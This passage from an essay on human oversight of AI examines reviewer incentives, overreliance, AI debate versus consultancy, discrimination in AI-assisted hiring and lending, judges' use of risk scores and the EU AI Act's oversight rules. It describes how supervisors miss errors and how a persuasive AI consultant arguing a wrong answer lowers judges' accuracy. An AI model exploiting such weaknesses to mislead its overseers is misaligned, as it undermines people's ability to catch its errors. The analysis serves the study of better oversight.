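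An experiment that pays only the participant leaves out this second motive. To include it, a researcher could deduct 1p from the participant's pay and £20 from a donation to charity for each missed error, which keeps the ratio of 1 to 2,000. A comparison group with no donation would show how much the harm to others matters.

### Fact-checkers at Google DeepMind

*Human-AI Complementarity*, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is one of the few studies that directly test pay in an oversight task, in this case a bonus for accuracy. Trained fact-checkers first established which of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot for real users were accurate. People recruited on Prolific then judged the sentences using web searches and, in some groups, help from an AI fact-checker. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and people working alone were right 75.1% of the time.

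However, people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident and was right only 60.5% of the time. The researchers tested ten versions of the task, with about 72 people in each, to see what kind of help improved human judgments of these sentences. The table shows the share of correct judgments in four of the groups, none of which had a bonus.

| What the AI provided | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
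|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | 64.9% | similar to no help | similar to no help |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.) The AI's verdict and reasoning helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Search results and quotations alone were the only kind of help that clearly improved accuracy overall.

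Three further groups could earn a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they rated at least six sentences and got 80% right. The bonus made no clear difference to overall accuracy among people without AI help. People who saw search results and quotations were 72.4% accurate with the bonus and 73.3% accurate without it. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict also did slightly worse with the bonus, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

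The bonus seemed to help unassisted people with the sentences that the AI got wrong. Their accuracy on those sentences rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which is barely significant (p = 0.049). But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than people without help. The bonus may have made people try harder on their own without making them more critical of an answer they were shown.

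This differs from the maze experiment, where a larger bonus reduced overreliance, and from Shaw and Nave's, where pay came with feedback. One possible reason is that it's easy to see when a line crosses a wall in a maze, while checking a fact-check can take as long as doing one. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers ran the assisted groups with a bonus a week after those without one.

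The bonus was also less generous than it looks. People rated about 14 sentences an hour. If the 80% rule applied to one hour's work, someone who was right 67% of the time had about an 11% chance of earning the bonus. Raising their accuracy to 73% would have increased that chance to 23%, and the increase was worth about seven minutes' pay, or 30 seconds' pay per sentence. Someone with 67% accuracy who rated only six sentences would have had a 36% chance, so the rule rewarded working slowly, and people with the bonus did slow down. A fixed payment for each correct judgment would be a better test of whether money reduces overreliance.

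Practice had a larger effect than the bonus. When the researchers tested the same pool of people again later, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An oversight tool that helps new staff may therefore make them less accurate a few months later.

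Jain and colleagues got the best results by accepting the AI's judgment when it was confident and sending the other sentences to people who saw the AI's search results and quotations. With a majority vote among those people, the combined system was right 91.3% of the time. The sentences sent to people made up 15% of the total but contained nearly half of the AI's errors.

Similar sorting would help the reviewer in the earlier example, but not enough to make checking worthwhile. If software could find a group of 150 cases in every 1,000 that contained half the bad ones, each check in that group would be worth about 17p to the reviewer but would cost £1. No person would look at the other half of the bad cases.

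### Judging arguments between AIs

Supervision is harder when the AI knows more than the supervisor. One proposal has two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong.

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hired student debaters from New York University and gave them information that the judges didn't have. Judges were more accurate with debates than with consultancy, where a single adviser argued for the right answer half the time. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. According to a review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), human judges were right 88% of the time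 after reading the debates and 60% of the time without them. Making the debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy, but making a lone consultant more persuasive reduced it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people recruited on Prolific judged claims about COVID-19, which many already had opinions about. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy. When the consultant disagreed with them, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

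Debate did not help the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind, who scored 64.9% with two opposing arguments and 67.3% with no help. They could search the web themselves, so the AI had less of an advantage over them, and earlier studies also found little benefit from debate when judges had the same information as the debaters. Pay is another possible explanation. The fact-checkers in this group earned an hourly rate with no accuracy bonus, and they had twice as much text to read in the debate version as in any other. Jain and colleagues suggest that some may have ignored the text. The study didn't test debate with a bonus, so it is unclear whether paying for accuracy would have made people read it.

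Suppose reading a debate takes ten minutes and raises participants' accuracy from 60% to 88%, and that they could earn £9 an hour elsewhere. If they receive a fixed sum for each judgment, skipping the debate saves them time worth £1.50. Reading raises their chance of a correct answer by 28 percentage points, so the bonus for a correct answer would have to be roughly £5.40 to make reading worthwhile. Participants paid by the hour would be less tempted to rush, but they would still have little reason to concentrate.

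In these experiments, a judge's wrong answer harmed nobody. The results are good evidence that debate can beat consultancy when judges lack information, and this may also be true for real supervisors. The 88% is a much weaker guide to how many errors a supervisor would catch, partly because errors may be much rarer in real work.

Suppose a supervisor catches 88% of bad outputs and correctly approves 88% of good ones. If one output in 1,000 is bad, they will probably catch it, but they will also reject about 120 good outputs. Fewer than one in 100 of their rejections will be correct. A real supervisor would soon learn that most of their rejections are wrong. They would then demand stronger evidence before rejecting anything, and so miss more bad outputs. This problem is smaller when people judge outputs to train a model that still makes frequent mistakes.

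### Hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or loan. Some decided alone, and others saw grades from either a "generic" AI, which used applicants' gender and nationality, or a "fair" one, which didn't.

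The applicants were 528 real members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an imaginary investment's proceeds to return to a lender. An employer earned about 17 cents for each sum their chosen applicant had solved, minus a €4.30 wage paid to the applicant. A banker received whatever the borrower had decided to repay. Gaudeul and colleagues used real applicants because participants might not care whom they chose if the applicants were hypothetical.

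Even so, the stakes were modest. An applicant who was not chosen lost a few euros rather than a job. Choosing an applicant who had solved ten more sums was worth €1.72 to an employer, but only one of the 12 choices counted, so each such choice was worth 14 cents on average.

The professionals often overrode the AI. When it graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and those with AI earned no more on average than those without. The AI was trained on the same applicants it later graded, which may have made it look more accurate than it would be with new people.

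The AI still changed who got chosen. The professionals favoured women when they had no AI and showed no gender preference with the fair AI. The generic AI led them to favour men over women and Germans over Italians. They followed the two AIs about equally often. Frequent overrides therefore don't show that oversight works, because people may reject an AI's good recommendations as readily as its discriminatory ones.

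The researchers had told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. But the payment rule rewarded them only for choosing productive or trustworthy applicants, so discrimination carried no financial penalty. In interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The experiment is good evidence that a warning and the power to override don't guarantee fair decisions when fairness earns no reward. A version that deducted money for discriminatory patterns of choice would show whether overseers can correct a biased AI when they have a financial reason to.

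*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul and colleagues, describes the main problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The low rate of agreement fits that description, but dislike of the AI is hard to distinguish from confidence in one's own judgment. Participants said in interviews that they were better than an AI at assessing individual cases. They also wanted feedback on whether decisions had turned out well, which the experiment didn't provide.

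### Judges with risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date. These scores often come from simple formulas rather than modern AI, but the judge is in a similar position to other overseers. The defendant's freedom and the public's safety are at stake, and the judge risks criticism or losing an election. A review by Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

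In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied courts in Virginia, which introduced risk scores in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion, but the scores did influence them. Offenders who just qualified for a recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

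Overall, the tool did not reduce imprisonment, and the researchers detected no drop in reoffending. Judges also seemed to use it less over time. The version published in 2024 also reported no detectable gain in public safety.

Judges had reason to disagree with the scores, because the tool rated young people as high-risk and judges traditionally treat youth as grounds for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, instead of the actual four. Calling these overrides underreliance would assume that a judge's only aim is to prevent crime. An experiment that pays people for predicting reoffending rests on the same assumption, so its override rate may be a poor guide to how judges act in court.

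Judges' personal stakes also differ by type of mistake. Several told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than detaining someone who wouldn't have. A recommendation to release can give a judge some protection, because the judge can point to it later. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and suggests that they made the consequences of mistakes less severe for judges. If so, judges may follow advice because it changes what they stand to lose, even when it gives them no new information. An ordinary accuracy bonus can't reproduce this, because a participant who makes a mistake loses the same amount whatever the AI recommended.

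The protection may be limited. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the typical Kentucky judge overrode the default of release without money bail for about two-thirds of low- and moderate-risk defendants.

Override rates alone can't show how much a tool influences a judge. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues measured this influence in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). In each of 1,891 cases, a formula recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge saw the recommendation in a random half of them.

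| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Chose release without a deposit when the tool recommended it | 85% | 89% |
| Disagreed with the tool overall | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with the tool in about three-quarters of cases after seeing its recommendation, but would have agreed in 70% of cases without it. The tool raised the rate of agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

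The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Nobody can observe what a person held in jail would have done if released, but random assignment let researchers compare error rates with and without the tool. The tool on its own would have done worse than the judge, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who wouldn't have offended. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, also suggested that the tool's recommendations might be too harsh. The judge's frequent overrides were therefore probably sensible on the whole, whereas the hiring and lending professionals usually gave up money by ignoring the AI.

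### What the EU requires of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

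These requirements don't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards, on quality management.

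A provider could try to satisfy the wording on automation bias with a warning and a training course, but people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. The fact-checkers at Google DeepMind saw repeated warnings that the AI could mislead them, and many still adopted its wrong verdicts. The warnings may have helped somewhat, but the experiment had no group without them for comparison. A questionnaire showing that staff understand automation bias would be weak evidence that they can oversee an AI.

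Stronger evidence would come from a workplace trial with planted errors, like the one suggested for radiologists. An employer could randomly assign staff to the existing oversight procedure or a new one, then measure how many wrong outputs each group corrects and how many right ones it rejects. For a random sample of cases, staff should decide without seeing the AI's output, as the judge in Dane County did, to show how the AI changes their decisions. The employer should also compare the final decisions with the AI's own, because oversight can make a good system's decisions worse.

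The employer would have to decide in advance what counts as success. Suppose it wants to show that reviewers catch more than 80% of errors, and they actually catch 90%. It would need about 85 errors for an 80% chance of showing this, or more if a few reviewers account for most of the misses. If one case in 1,000 contains an error, reviewers would have to check about 85,000 cases. Planting another 20 errors per 1,000 cases would reduce that to about 4,000.

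Even a fairly small employer could run such a trial, and its staff would face the real consequences of their jobs, as they must if the trial is to support a claim about how often professionals catch errors. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and the trial should last for months, because attention may fade. A good result would also apply only while the employer kept planting errors. Once it stopped, a reviewer like the one in the first example would again expect a benefit of only 5p from spending £1 on a check.
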